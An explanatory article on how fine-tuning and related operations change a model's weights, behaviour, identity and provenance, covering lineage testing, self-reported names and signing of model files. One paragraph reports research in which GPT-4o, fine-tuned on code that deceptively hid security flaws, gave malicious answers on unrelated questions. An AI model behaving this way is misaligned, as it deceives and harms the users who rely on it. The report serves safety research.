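# How fine-tuning changes an AI model's identity and provenance

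## What it means for two models to be the same, related or different

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model. A developer takes a model that someone else has trained at great expense and trains it a little more on a narrower set of examples, so that it is better suited to one job. The result is a different file that may behave differently and can be released under a new name, but it keeps most of what the original could do. Whether it still counts as the original matters in practice because licences, security warnings and some laws attach to particular models. A model's provenance is its history, including the models it came from. Its lineage is the part of that history that covers which saved version descends from which.

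Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing models, counted more than 2 million public models there in 2025. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, has released some 460 of them and says that other people have made more than 300,000 further models from those, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's own count for Qwen, quoted by Constellation Research, is 151,448, about half Alibaba's figure. Any such count depends on what one accepts as a descendant, and usually also on whether uploaders name the parent model. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face specify one.

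### Weights, and what people do to them

A language model has an architecture, which specifies the arithmetic a computer performs on an input, and weights, the numbers used in that arithmetic. Training sets the weights. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 gigabytes. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment, and the "model" people download is usually one of many checkpoints from the same training run. A model whose weights were computed from an existing model's weights is a derivative of that model. The model at the start of a fine-tuning run is called the base model, or the parent.

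Fine-tuning picks up the base model's weights and goes on adjusting them, either to bring the model's answers closer to a set of example answers or, in reinforcement learning, to earn its answers a higher score. The weights sit in large rectangular grids, or matrices. Full fine-tuning replaces a matrix $W$ with $W + \Delta W$, where any entry of $\Delta W$ can differ from zero. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper variant that leaves $W$ alone and trains two thin matrices whose product is the change:

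$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a full update adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, LoRA adjusts 131,072, less than 1% as many. The developer can publish $B$ and $A$ by themselves as an "adapter", a small file that contains none of the base model's weights and is useless without them. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that an adapter works properly only with the exact checkpoint it started from, and that no packaging system enforces the match.

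Merging combines several models of the same architecture by averaging their corresponding weights. If two models are merged, a weight of 0.40 in one and 0.50 in the other becomes 0.45. The result has more than one parent, and merging requires no training and sometimes no graphics processor. *Model Merging* (2026) puts merges at roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Merges are much rarer than other kinds of derivative across Hugging Face as a whole, so the leaderboard figure probably reflects what people do when they want a high score.

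Quantization stores each weight less precisely. Using 4 bits per weight instead of 16 shrinks the 16-gigabyte file to about 4 gigabytes and changes the model's answers slightly, because each weight is rounded to the nearest available value. Pruning removes individual weights, often the ones closest to zero, or whole layers.

Unlike all of these, distillation passes on a model's behaviour but not its weights. Someone collects a "teacher" model's answers to many questions and trains a "student" model to give the same answers. The student can have a different size and architecture. Its maker doesn't need the teacher's weights, so the technique also works on models available only through a website. A student is therefore not a derivative of its teacher in the sense above, although the Model Provenance Constitution, a set of rules from the network-equipment company Cisco, counts distillation as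 a link between two models.

Real lineages mix these steps. *GLiDE* (2026) describes a model for choosing among fixed options that began as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Its developers first trained that model to reason at length. They then altered it to take in its whole input at once and to pick from a list of up to 255 options, while distilling into it the decisions that the reasoning version reached after thinking. Five short rounds of training followed. After each round $r$ they averaged the newly trained weights $\tilde\theta_r$ with the weights $\theta_{r-1}$ from which the round had started:

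$$\theta_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\theta_{r-1} + \tilde\theta_r\right)$$

If training moved the weights by $\delta$, the average keeps $\delta/2$, so each round moves the model halfway back towards its parent. Finally, running the last stage of training twice from the same checkpoint produced two sibling models that differ only through the randomness of training. The finished model can be traced back to Qwen3.8-27B without a break, even though it has a new name, a new kind of output and a different way of reading.

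### Four questions inside the word "identity"

Suppose that Harbour, a legal-software firm, downloads an open model named Alder, trains it for a day on its own contracts, and publishes the result as Clerk. (The firm and both models are fictional.) Is Clerk the same model as Alder? This question could mean four things: whether the two are the same file, whether their weights descend from the same checkpoint, whether they behave the same, or whether they have the same name, publisher and legal status.

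Clerk and Alder are different files, so they would have different hashes. A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file, and it changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. Having the same hash is the strictest meaning of identity and the easiest to check, but it is brittle. If Harbour saved Alder's weights in another file format, without any training, the hash would change just as completely. Harbour also couldn't count on getting Clerk's file again by repeating the day of training. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that the order in which graphics processors finish their work affects rounding, and the tiny differences compound until two runs of the same procedure end in different weights.

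The answer is different for lineage, because Clerk's weights come from Alder's, and both trace back to whatever checkpoint Alder came from. Further training can add to that history and make the evidence of it fainter, but cannot undo it. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes descent, which either happened or did not, from resemblance, which comes in degrees.

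In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used a snapshot of 1.86 million Hugging Face models to trace 146 derivatives of one model in IBM's Granite series. The family tree spans five generations, including the original model. That model had 18 direct children, of which five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantized copies. All the later generations came from two of the fine-tunes. The tree omits undeclared descendants because it relies on what uploaders declared.

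A shared design does not prove shared descent, however. Cisco notes that origin is hard to establish because models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral use many of the same building blocks. The 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 2 share a name, a maker and most of their design, but neither version's weights came from the other's.

Clerk still behaves partly like Alder. It drafts a lease in Harbour's house style, but its answer to a chemistry question will probably be close to Alder's. How similar the two models are therefore depends on the questions asked and on how heavily Harbour trained Clerk. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) builds on this similarity. Fine-tuning mostly adapts a model to a task and leaves much of its output unchanged, so a derivative tends to agree with its parent more often than an unrelated model does. But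 unrelated models also agree sometimes, if only because many questions have an obvious answer, so no fixed percentage of matching answers can separate related models from unrelated ones.

Clerk's name and publisher are both new, since Harbour chose the name and publishes the model. Its legal status is less clear, because Alder's licence may impose conditions on anything made from Alder, whatever licence Harbour states on the download page. Laufer and colleagues found that the licences differed in about 15% of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models. When a derivative of a model under Google's Gemma licence changes licence, it most often moves to Apache 2.0 or MIT. The Gemma terms require anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on those terms too, but the new licences do not.

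NVIDIA's Nemotron models are a real counterpart to Clerk. They share a brand and an American publisher, but of the 46 that Chang and colleagues examined in one catalogue, 27 have weights descended from Qwen, nine from Meta's Llama, and only ten from NVIDIA's own models. Another Nemotron model, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, is a fine-tune of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on answers from its own model, R1. Its weights therefore trace back to Alibaba and some of its behaviour to DeepSeek, although NVIDIA released it under its own name. The documentation states this ancestry, but calling the model simply "American" or "Chinese" describes it poorly.

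One name can also cover several different models. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that a quantized copy typically keeps its parent's name even though its numerical behaviour changes. They also cite a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 fell from 84% to 51% accuracy at identifying prime numbers within three months. Customers could not go back to the earlier version.

The name is the publisher's free choice whatever happens to the model. File, descent and behaviour depend on the operation:

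| What someone does with a model | Same file? | Do the weights descend from it? | Same behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies it and renames it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quantizes it | No | Yes | Nearly |
| Prunes it | No | Yes | Nearly, if the cut is small |
| Fine-tunes it | No | Yes | Partly |
| Merges it with another model | No | Yes, and from the other model too | Partly |
| Distils it into a separate model | No | No | Partly |
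| Trains a model of the same design from scratch | No | No | Only by coincidence or through shared data |

### Who needs to know, and what they can see

Alder's owner may want to know whether Clerk, or some product that never mentions Alder, contains Alder's weights. A buyer of Clerk worries about restrictive licences, and about legal complications if the model turns out to descend from one trained in a jurisdiction subject to export controls, both of which are listed in Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). An auditor investigating a security incident has to find out whether the fault comes from Clerk's own fine-tuning or from Alder. If it comes from Alder, every other descendant of Alder may have it too. A regulator needs to know whether Harbour has made a new model, and so has a model developer's duties, or has only adapted someone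 else's.

What these people can establish depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, an examiner can inspect the weights, and so can compare files and test descent directly. With black-box access, the examiner can only send questions and read answers. Some services also return the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next words, which are more informative than the text alone but much less so than the weights. Harbour published Clerk's weights, so anyone can examine them. If Harbour had only offered Clerk through a website, Alder's owner would have to infer descent from behaviour, which is risky because distillation or coincidence can also make models behave alike. An auditor working for Harbour, or a regulator with the power to demand the file, could still examine the weights.

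### How to read a test result

Any such test makes mistakes, and how much they matter depends on who is relying on the test. Suppose Alder's owner tests 1,000 models, 50 of which descend from Alder. The test flags 60 models, and 45 of those are true descendants. The other 15 are false positives, which are unrelated models that the test flags. The five descendants it misses are false negatives. The test's precision, the share of flagged models that are true descendants, is 45 out of 60, or 75%. Its recall, the share of true descendants that it finds, is 45 out of 50, or 90%.

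The test wrongly flagged only 15 of 950 unrelated models, under 2%, but a quarter of all the models it flagged were false positives, because unrelated models far outnumbered descendants. On an even mix of descendants and unrelated models, its precision would be about 98%. Researchers often evaluate on roughly even mixes, so an owner who searches all of Hugging Face should expect lower precision than the published figure.

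A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect and only chance were at work. Chang and colleagues computed one for the Nemotron models. For each of the 46 they found the 100 most similar models in a catalogue of 1,159, judging by behaviour, and noted what share of those neighbours were Qwen models. The average was 28.1% for the Nemotron models with Qwen weights, 20.4% for those with NVIDIA's own weights and 3.9% for those with Llama weights. To see whether luck could produce that ordering, they shuffled the 46 shares among the three groups 100,000 times and counted the shuffles, $r$, in which the ordering came out at least as strong:

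$$p = \frac{r+1}{100{,}001}$$

The p-value was 0.00002, which corresponds to one shuffle out of 100,000. Chance is a very poor explanation for the ordering, even though several of the models belong to the same series and are not fully independent. But the p-value applies to the three groups, and an owner or buyer usually cares about one model. Individual models with Qwen weights had Qwen shares from 0% to 54%, and those with NVIDIA's own weights had shares from 1% to 38%, so a Nemotron model with a share of 25% could belong to either group.

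## What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves in place

Some Nemotron models still resemble Qwen after NVIDIA's training because fine-tuning starts from weights that already work and usually changes them only slightly. A slight change can still alter a model's answers about politics or about which company made it, while its score on a maths exam stays almost the same.

### How far the weights move

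LoRA, which turns a weight matrix $W$ into $W' = W + BA$, is the easiest case to follow because its limits are explicit. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in the earlier example, where the rank is 16, the developer trains only 0.78% as many numbers as in full fine-tuning. That does not mean that 99% of $W$ stays as it was. The change to the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$(BA)_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{16} B_{ik}A_{kj}$$

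and a sum of 16 products is almost never exactly zero, so adding $BA$ alters nearly every entry. What LoRA restricts is how the alterations vary together. If $x$ is the list of 4,096 numbers that reaches the matrix, then

$$W'x = Wx + B(Ax)$$

and $Ax$ is only 16 numbers long. An input for which those 16 numbers are close to zero passes through almost as if the training had never happened. This is one way in which a model can pick up a new habit with contracts while its answers about chemistry barely change.

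The rank of a change is the number of independent directions it uses, which is at most 16 here. Full fine-tuning has no such limit. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured the rank of the changes in four models after full fine-tuning and found that it was more than 99% of the maximum in each. This doesn't show that training changed everything equally, because a matrix of random numbers scores just as high, as Altaf (2026) points out in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*. Most of the directions contribute little to the change. In a fine-tuned copy of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the strongest direction accounted for 4.2% of the change (by sum of squares), compared with 0.6% in random numbers.

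*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) compares whole training stages in published models with 7 or 8 billion weights. It divides the size of each stage's change to the weights by the size of the weights before that stage, where size means the square root of the sum of squares. Supervised fine-tuning trains on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

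| Training stage | Distance moved, as a share of the weights' size | Effect on outputs, relative to a random change of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| A long stretch of pretraining | 37–38% | 0.78–0.95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| DPO | roughly 0.01–0.1% | 378–22,570 |

Altaf measured the distance differently, using the cosine between two sets of weights, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. All seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models had cosines of at least 0.99. If the change is at right angles to the original weights, a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a move of about 14%, close to the figure for supervised fine-tuning in the table.

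Alibaba's specialist models for maths and code moved further from their base models, with cosines of only 0.20 to 0.60, because Alibaba trained them on far more data. The measurement also depends on comparing a model with the right parent. Altaf compared the supervised fine-tune of OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model, with the main published version of its base and got a cosine of 0.00. The cosine was 0.995 with the likely parent, an intermediate checkpoint in a side branch of the same download page.

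### Why a small change can have a large effect

The last column of the table gives what Shiromani calls leverage, which is how many times more a training stage shifts the model's outputs than a random change to the weights of the same size. The experiment measured shifts in the model's probabilities for the next word on a mixture of web text, chat, maths and code. It used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. The DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B moved the weights by only 0.085% but had a leverage of 1,452. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the size of the change, so a random change would have to be $\sqrt{1452} \approx 38$ times as large, about 3.2% of the weights' size, to shift the outputs as much.

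Training achieves this through a huge number of tiny, coordinated adjustments. When Shiromani kept the size of every adjustment in that DPO stage but randomised its direction, the effect on the outputs fell about a thousandfold. In *BitDelta*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) kept only the direction of each weight's change, which takes one bit per weight, and a shared scale for each matrix. Models of up to 70 billion weights performed almost as well as before. The directions of the changes evidently account for most of what fine-tuning adds.

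Leverage measures how much the outputs change, not whether they improve. Altaf added random numbers to a model's weights, matching the total size of its real post-training update, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 60% to 5%. The random update also left the effective rank of the weights almost unchanged, which undercuts other researchers' claim that post-training must be superficial because it hardly changes that rank.

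The effect of fine-tuning also depends on which parameters change. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that trained only a random subset of LoRA's parameters. The weights moved about as far as when the researchers chose the subset deliberately, but the model's predictions stayed close to the base model's.

### Why reinforcement learning seems to leave most weights alone

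Mukherjee and colleagues compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights did not change. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged even after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The researchers then repeated two of their own training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models were almost the same as the first ones, with 94% and 90.5% of the weights matching and equal or better test scores.

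Reinforcement learning leaves many of a model's stored weights unchanged, and later experiments attribute much of this to rounding rather than to training that affects only a small part of the network. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about eight significant binary digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain that this format rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. For a weight of 0.05, the threshold is about 0.0002, some 65 times larger than a typical reinforcement learning step of about 0.000003. The training software usually keeps a more precise copy in which the steps add up, so a weight that moves in the same direction for long enough does eventually change in the stored file. Miahi and Belilovsky found that training acted on about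 99% of the weights at every step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values were the same after the step as before it.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested the explanation in *RL's Razor* by repeating their training in a 32-bit format. The resulting models performed identically but no longer had unchanged weights. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a counting method better suited to bfloat16 and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

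Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. They took five models that different teams had produced from one parent by reinforcement learning, with different data and methods, and looked at which weights had changed in one middle layer. The overlap between any two models averaged about 0.58 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. They think the overlap arises because the parent's existing structure steers the larger changes towards particular places. Reinforcement learning thus seems to change nearly all the weights slightly, some more than others, and rounding hides the smallest changes. Rounding helps when comparing two files, because a large share of identical values is hard to explain except by descent, though a supervised fine-tune of the same parent may have hardly any identical values.

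### What makes a model forget

Shenfeld and colleagues also asked what determines how much a model forgets when it learns something new. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or the use of software tools, dozens of times with different settings, then tested it on unrelated skills such as general knowledge and programming. With reinforcement learning, scores on the unrelated skills stayed nearly level as performance on the new task improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but reduced the unrelated skills more. When the new task was maths, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in those skills.

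The best predictor of the loss was the KL divergence between the old and new models' answers on the new task:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the base model gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the fine-tuned model does.

A hypothetical example shows why the training method matters. Suppose a model solves a type of problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 30%. Reinforcement learning rewards any correct answer, so both methods can grow in proportion, to 84% and 14%, with 2% still wrong. The divergence from the original model is then 0.58. If a developer instead trains the model on example answers that all use method B, it might end at 1% for A, 97% for B and 2% wrong. This model is equally accurate, but its divergence is 3.04 because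 training has nearly eliminated method A, which also gave correct answers.

Divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network built to test the idea, and 71% in the language models. Measures of the size of the weight change accounted for 34% to 58% in the small network. The researchers worked out which correct labels would keep that network closest to its starting point and trained it on those. It forgot less than with reinforcement learning, so the training method affects forgetting mainly through the answers it leads the model towards. The researchers don't know why divergence on a new task should damage old skills, and they didn't test the largest models.

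Fine-tuning can damage a good model if the training is long, uses narrow data, or has a high learning rate, which controls the size of each step. Shenfeld and colleagues saw old skills deteriorate rapidly as they pushed supervised fine-tuning towards the highest scores on science and tool use. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, reinforcement learning became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005.

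Training repeatedly on the same data can do damage that does not show at first. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) compares adapters trained once on a set of worked solutions with adapters trained on the same solutions about eight times. The repeatedly trained adapters had moved the weights furthest and were fragile when training continued. After five more updates on a different kind of data, one repeatedly trained model's weights had moved 0.54%, against 0.31% for the once-trained model, excluding the final output layer. Anyone who builds on such a model inherits this fragility, which an ordinary benchmark run beforehand may not reveal.

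### Models before and after

In 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 that answers questions the original avoided for political reasons. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, experts listed about 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity then collected 40,000 prompts on them and trained the model on factual answers written in R1's style of reasoning. On 1,000 test prompts, the share of censored answers fell from about 85% to zero. General knowledge and maths scores moved by a few tenths of a point, with one exception. On AIME 2024, a high-school maths competition, the score fell by 1.16 points, which is about a third of one of its 30 problems.

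According to Perplexity's *R1 1776* model card, human annotators and language models judged the political answers. Perplexity was therefore evaluating its own model, on the kind of question it had trained the model for, but the change is so large that its direction is hardly in doubt.

Tenet, a model from the legal AI company Harvey, is a newer and more complicated example. It began as Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Harvey trained it on about 1,750 simulated legal assignments, using reinforcement learning and a rank-64 LoRA that covered the whole network. Most of the scores below come from *Post-Training Kimi K3 with Harvey for Long-Horizon Legal Work* by Fireworks, the firm that supplied the training platform.

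| Derivative | Test | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776 | Sensitive questions censored | about 85% | 0% |
| R1 1776 | AIME 2024 (maths) | 80.96% | 79.8% |
| Tenet | Legal Agent Benchmark | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| Tenet | Legal Agent Benchmark, contracts | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Tenet | APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Tenet | Redline Bench (contract negotiation) | 49.3% | 55.5% |
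| Tenet | PRBench, hard questions (law and finance) | 36.0% | 36.8% |

The near-doubling of the score on the Legal Agent Benchmark may reflect only a small improvement in the quality of the work. A task counts as passed only if the result meets all of its criteria, which average 50 per task. If each task had exactly 50 independent criteria, raising the pass rate on each criterion from 95.6% to 96.8% would lift the score from 10.8% to 19.7%.

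Some of the other gains come from the harness, the software that gives a model its files and tools. Without fine-tuning, Kimi K3 scores 67.5% on APEX Agents in Harvey's harness, so fine-tuning accounts for only 6.5 of the 15.2 points in the table. Kimi reports that the base model scored 26.7% on the Legal Agent Benchmark in another company's set-up, higher than Tenet's score in Harvey's. The contracts result is based on 50 tasks, so each task is worth two points.

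Tenet also did about as well as Kimi K3 on tests of legal knowledge, including the PRBench questions, where Harvey says the small gain was not statistically significant. This fits the finding that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. But Harvey describes no tests outside law and finance, so its results don't show whether Tenet is still as good as Kimi K3 in other subjects, such as chemistry.

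Tests that cover only the subject of the fine-tuning can miss much of what changed. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the new model gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class, so the flawed code alone did not cause it. The effect seems to have depended on whether the assistant was deceiving someone. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, even when the developer does not intend it.

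### The name a model gives for itself

Many models sometimes give the wrong name when asked what they are, so asking is an easy but fallible test of a model's origin. *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test of 190 models with short questions such as "Who are you?" and no other instructions. About 60% of the models gave a name that didn't match their official one at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. Both figures can be true because even a rare error is likely to appear if a model is asked enough times. A model that gives a wrong name 1% of the time has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 answers.

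The wrong names that models give themselves are hard to explain by descent from other models. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a LessWrong survey from March 2026, records DeepSeek V3 calling itself ChatGPT and Kimi K2.5 introducing itself as Anthropic's Claude. It also records Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked in Chinese, calling itself ChatGPT in reply to one prompt and DeepSeek in reply to another. If self-reported names showed whose weights a model contained, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would contain weights from both ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

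A model cannot look up who made it, so it gives a likely answer based on the text it was trained on. The web contains many conversations in which an assistant says that it is ChatGPT, and a developer who distils another company's model may copy that model's introductions too. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found this kind of misidentification in seven of 27 models. They also compared the models' answers more generally and concluded that the seven were not copies of the models they named. This is decent evidence against simple relabelling but weaker evidence against distillation, since a model trained on some of another's answers can still differ from it in most respects.

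It is often unclear whether distillation explains why a model claims to be another model. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* quotes a figure of 40% for how often Kimi K3 claims to be Claude when asked directly. The commenter doubts that distillation is the explanation, because a company that trained on Claude's answers could easily have replaced the name first.

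Developers can also change the name a model gives itself without changing where its weights came from. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) questioned 16 models indirectly, through stories, hypothetical situations and pictures, with up to three follow-up questions. The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 0% to 82%. These rates overstate what an ordinary user would see, because the prompts were designed to provoke mistakes, but they are more useful for comparing versions. The rate fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suspect that the developers gave the later versions stronger identity training, but haven't confirmed it.

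When a model gives the wrong name for itself, that may be a reason to investigate its training data, but it doesn't establish which model it was built from. A correct name doesn't establish this either, because anyone who fine-tunes a model can include a few examples that teach it a new name, and anyone who runs it can use a hidden instruction to tell it what name to give.

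## Hashes and digital signatures on model files

A file's hash can't change unless the file does, which makes it more reliable than the name a model gives for itself, since a developer can train the model to give any name. To sign a model, a publisher hashes its files and signs the list of hashes. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that the files are exactly the ones the publisher approved. Signing protects well against tampering but is a poor way to recognise a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning always produces new files with different hashes.

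### What one changed bit does

Suppose a model has a single weight, 0.50, which its developer stores in eight bits as the whole number 50. Changing the last bit turns 50 into 51, so the weight becomes 0.51. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f.

| Weight | Bits in the file | First 16 characters of the SHA-256 hash |
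|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 00110010 | d4735e3a265e16ee |
| 0.51 | 00110011 | 4e07408562bedb8b |

The first 64 bits of the two hashes differ in 33 places, and two random numbers would differ in 32 on average. (Anyone can reproduce the hashes from a text file that contains only the character 2 or 3, because computers store those characters as 50 and 51.)

A hash can show that two files are identical but not that they are nearly identical. In some models, reinforcement learning leaves most of the stored weights unchanged, yet the new file's hash is no more similar to the original's than to an unrelated model's.

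### Signing a model, step by step

The main standard comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. For the fictional model Alder, the process would go like this:

1. Alder's maker runs a program that hashes every file in the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads.
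2. The program lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. It computes a signature from the manifest and a private key, which only the maker has.
4. The maker publishes the model with the manifest and signature in a separate file, leaving the model's own files as they were.
5. A user's program checks the signature with the maker's public key, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

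A single signed manifest shows which files belong together. If each file had its own signature instead, someone could combine the weights from one release with the settings from another, and every signature would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adds that separate hashes let a computer process several files at once and let users check only the files they need.

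The third step is easiest to see with RSA, an older signature method, and very small numbers. Let the public key be the pair 33 and 3, the private key 7, and the manifest's hash 4. The signer computes

$$4^7 \bmod 33 = 16$$

where "mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33. Anyone can check the signature, 16, by computing $16^3 \bmod 33$, which gives 4 again. If somebody tampers with a file and the manifest's hash becomes 5, the old signature no longer fits. A forger could find this private key by trial and error, but real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming any algorithms, and said that the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected.

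A user also has to know whose key it is. Many publishers use Sigstore, an open-source signing system that ties signatures to login accounts. The publisher logs in with an account such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to a temporary key for about ten minutes. The publisher signs and throws the key away, so there is no long-lived key to steal. According to the documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a public log records each signing event and nobody can delete entries, so publishers can watch for signatures they didn't make. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes one flaw in Sigstore, fixed in November 2026, that let anyone with a single stolen login token keep producing valid signatures indefinitely.

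The user must tell the verification program which identity to expect, because otherwise a signature from anyone would pass. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to check for a particular IBM address.

### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, that signs each model automatically when its author uploads it. Signing is not widespread in other software either. Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2025) cite surveys that found low adoption and poor-quality signatures.

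NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them. CoSAI recommends an additional signature at the end of training, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication.

A signature on a model file protects users only if someone checks it. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that checking is still a manual job in the systems that load models onto servers. KServe, a widely used one, usually downloads and runs whatever the storage site returns. Speed is not a good reason to skip the check, since hashing a 140-gigabyte model as it downloaded added less than 0.1% to the download time. Hashing it afterwards in a separate pass added 53%, or about 20 minutes. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe hash during the download and refuse to start a model whose signature is missing, because an attacker who controls the storage could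 otherwise avoid the check by deleting the signature.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with control of the signer's key or account approved these exact files, but it does not show that the files are safe. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a computer-vision project. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) recounts that the first malicious releases came out of the project's own release system with valid signed records. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked token, and those releases had no signed records. The records helped investigators separate the two batches, but would not have warned a user about the first.

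The signature on an old version of a model also stays valid. Kliukovkin points out that an attacker who controls the storage can replace a model with an earlier version, perhaps one with a known fault, or with a different model from the same publisher. To prevent this, the user has to check the model's name and version as well as the signer.

When Harbour, the fictional legal-software firm, fine-tunes Alder into Clerk, Clerk's files don't match Alder's manifest, so the check fails. It would also fail for a corrupted download of Alder, a copy of Alder in another file format, or an unrelated model, so a failed check doesn't show whether a model descends from Alder. A missing signature doesn't show this either, because Harbour can copy the weights without Alder's signature file. If the owner had planted a mark in the weights themselves, Harbour would copy the mark along with them.

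Harbour can also sign Clerk as its own work, and the signature will be valid. CoSAI counts protection of intellectual property among the benefits of signing, but while signing stops Harbour from passing off its own model as the work of Alder's maker, Harbour can still claim Alder as its own. If Harbour published Alder's files unchanged, the maker could point to the identical hashes and an earlier signature in Sigstore's log, but the hashes would no longer match if Harbour saved the weights in a different format.

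Alder's signature would still verify if Harbour had used LoRA and published only the adapter, because users would download Alder separately. The adapter would need a signature from Harbour. If a developer fine-tunes only some layers and leaves the others in separate, untouched files, those files also keep their hashes. A matching hash on a large file of weights is then strong evidence of copying, but a matching hash on a tokenizer file is not, because unrelated models can share a tokenizer.

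### Approved lists, banned lists and quantized copies

An organisation might keep an allowlist of hashes and run only models that match it. The list would reject any copy of Alder that someone had converted or quantized, even if the change was harmless. A blocklist, by contrast, can miss dangerous models. If a security agency found a dangerous fault in Alder and blocked its hash, the blocklist would still allow a copy of Alder with a single bit changed. It would also allow Clerk, which could have the same fault.

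Quantization makes this a common problem, because people who run models on their own computers usually download a quantized copy made by a third party. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) gives the example of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which one publisher offers in 23 quantized versions. A signature on the original weights covers none of them. The publisher could sign the quantized files, but that would only show who made them, and a dishonest publisher could also validly sign a sabotaged copy.

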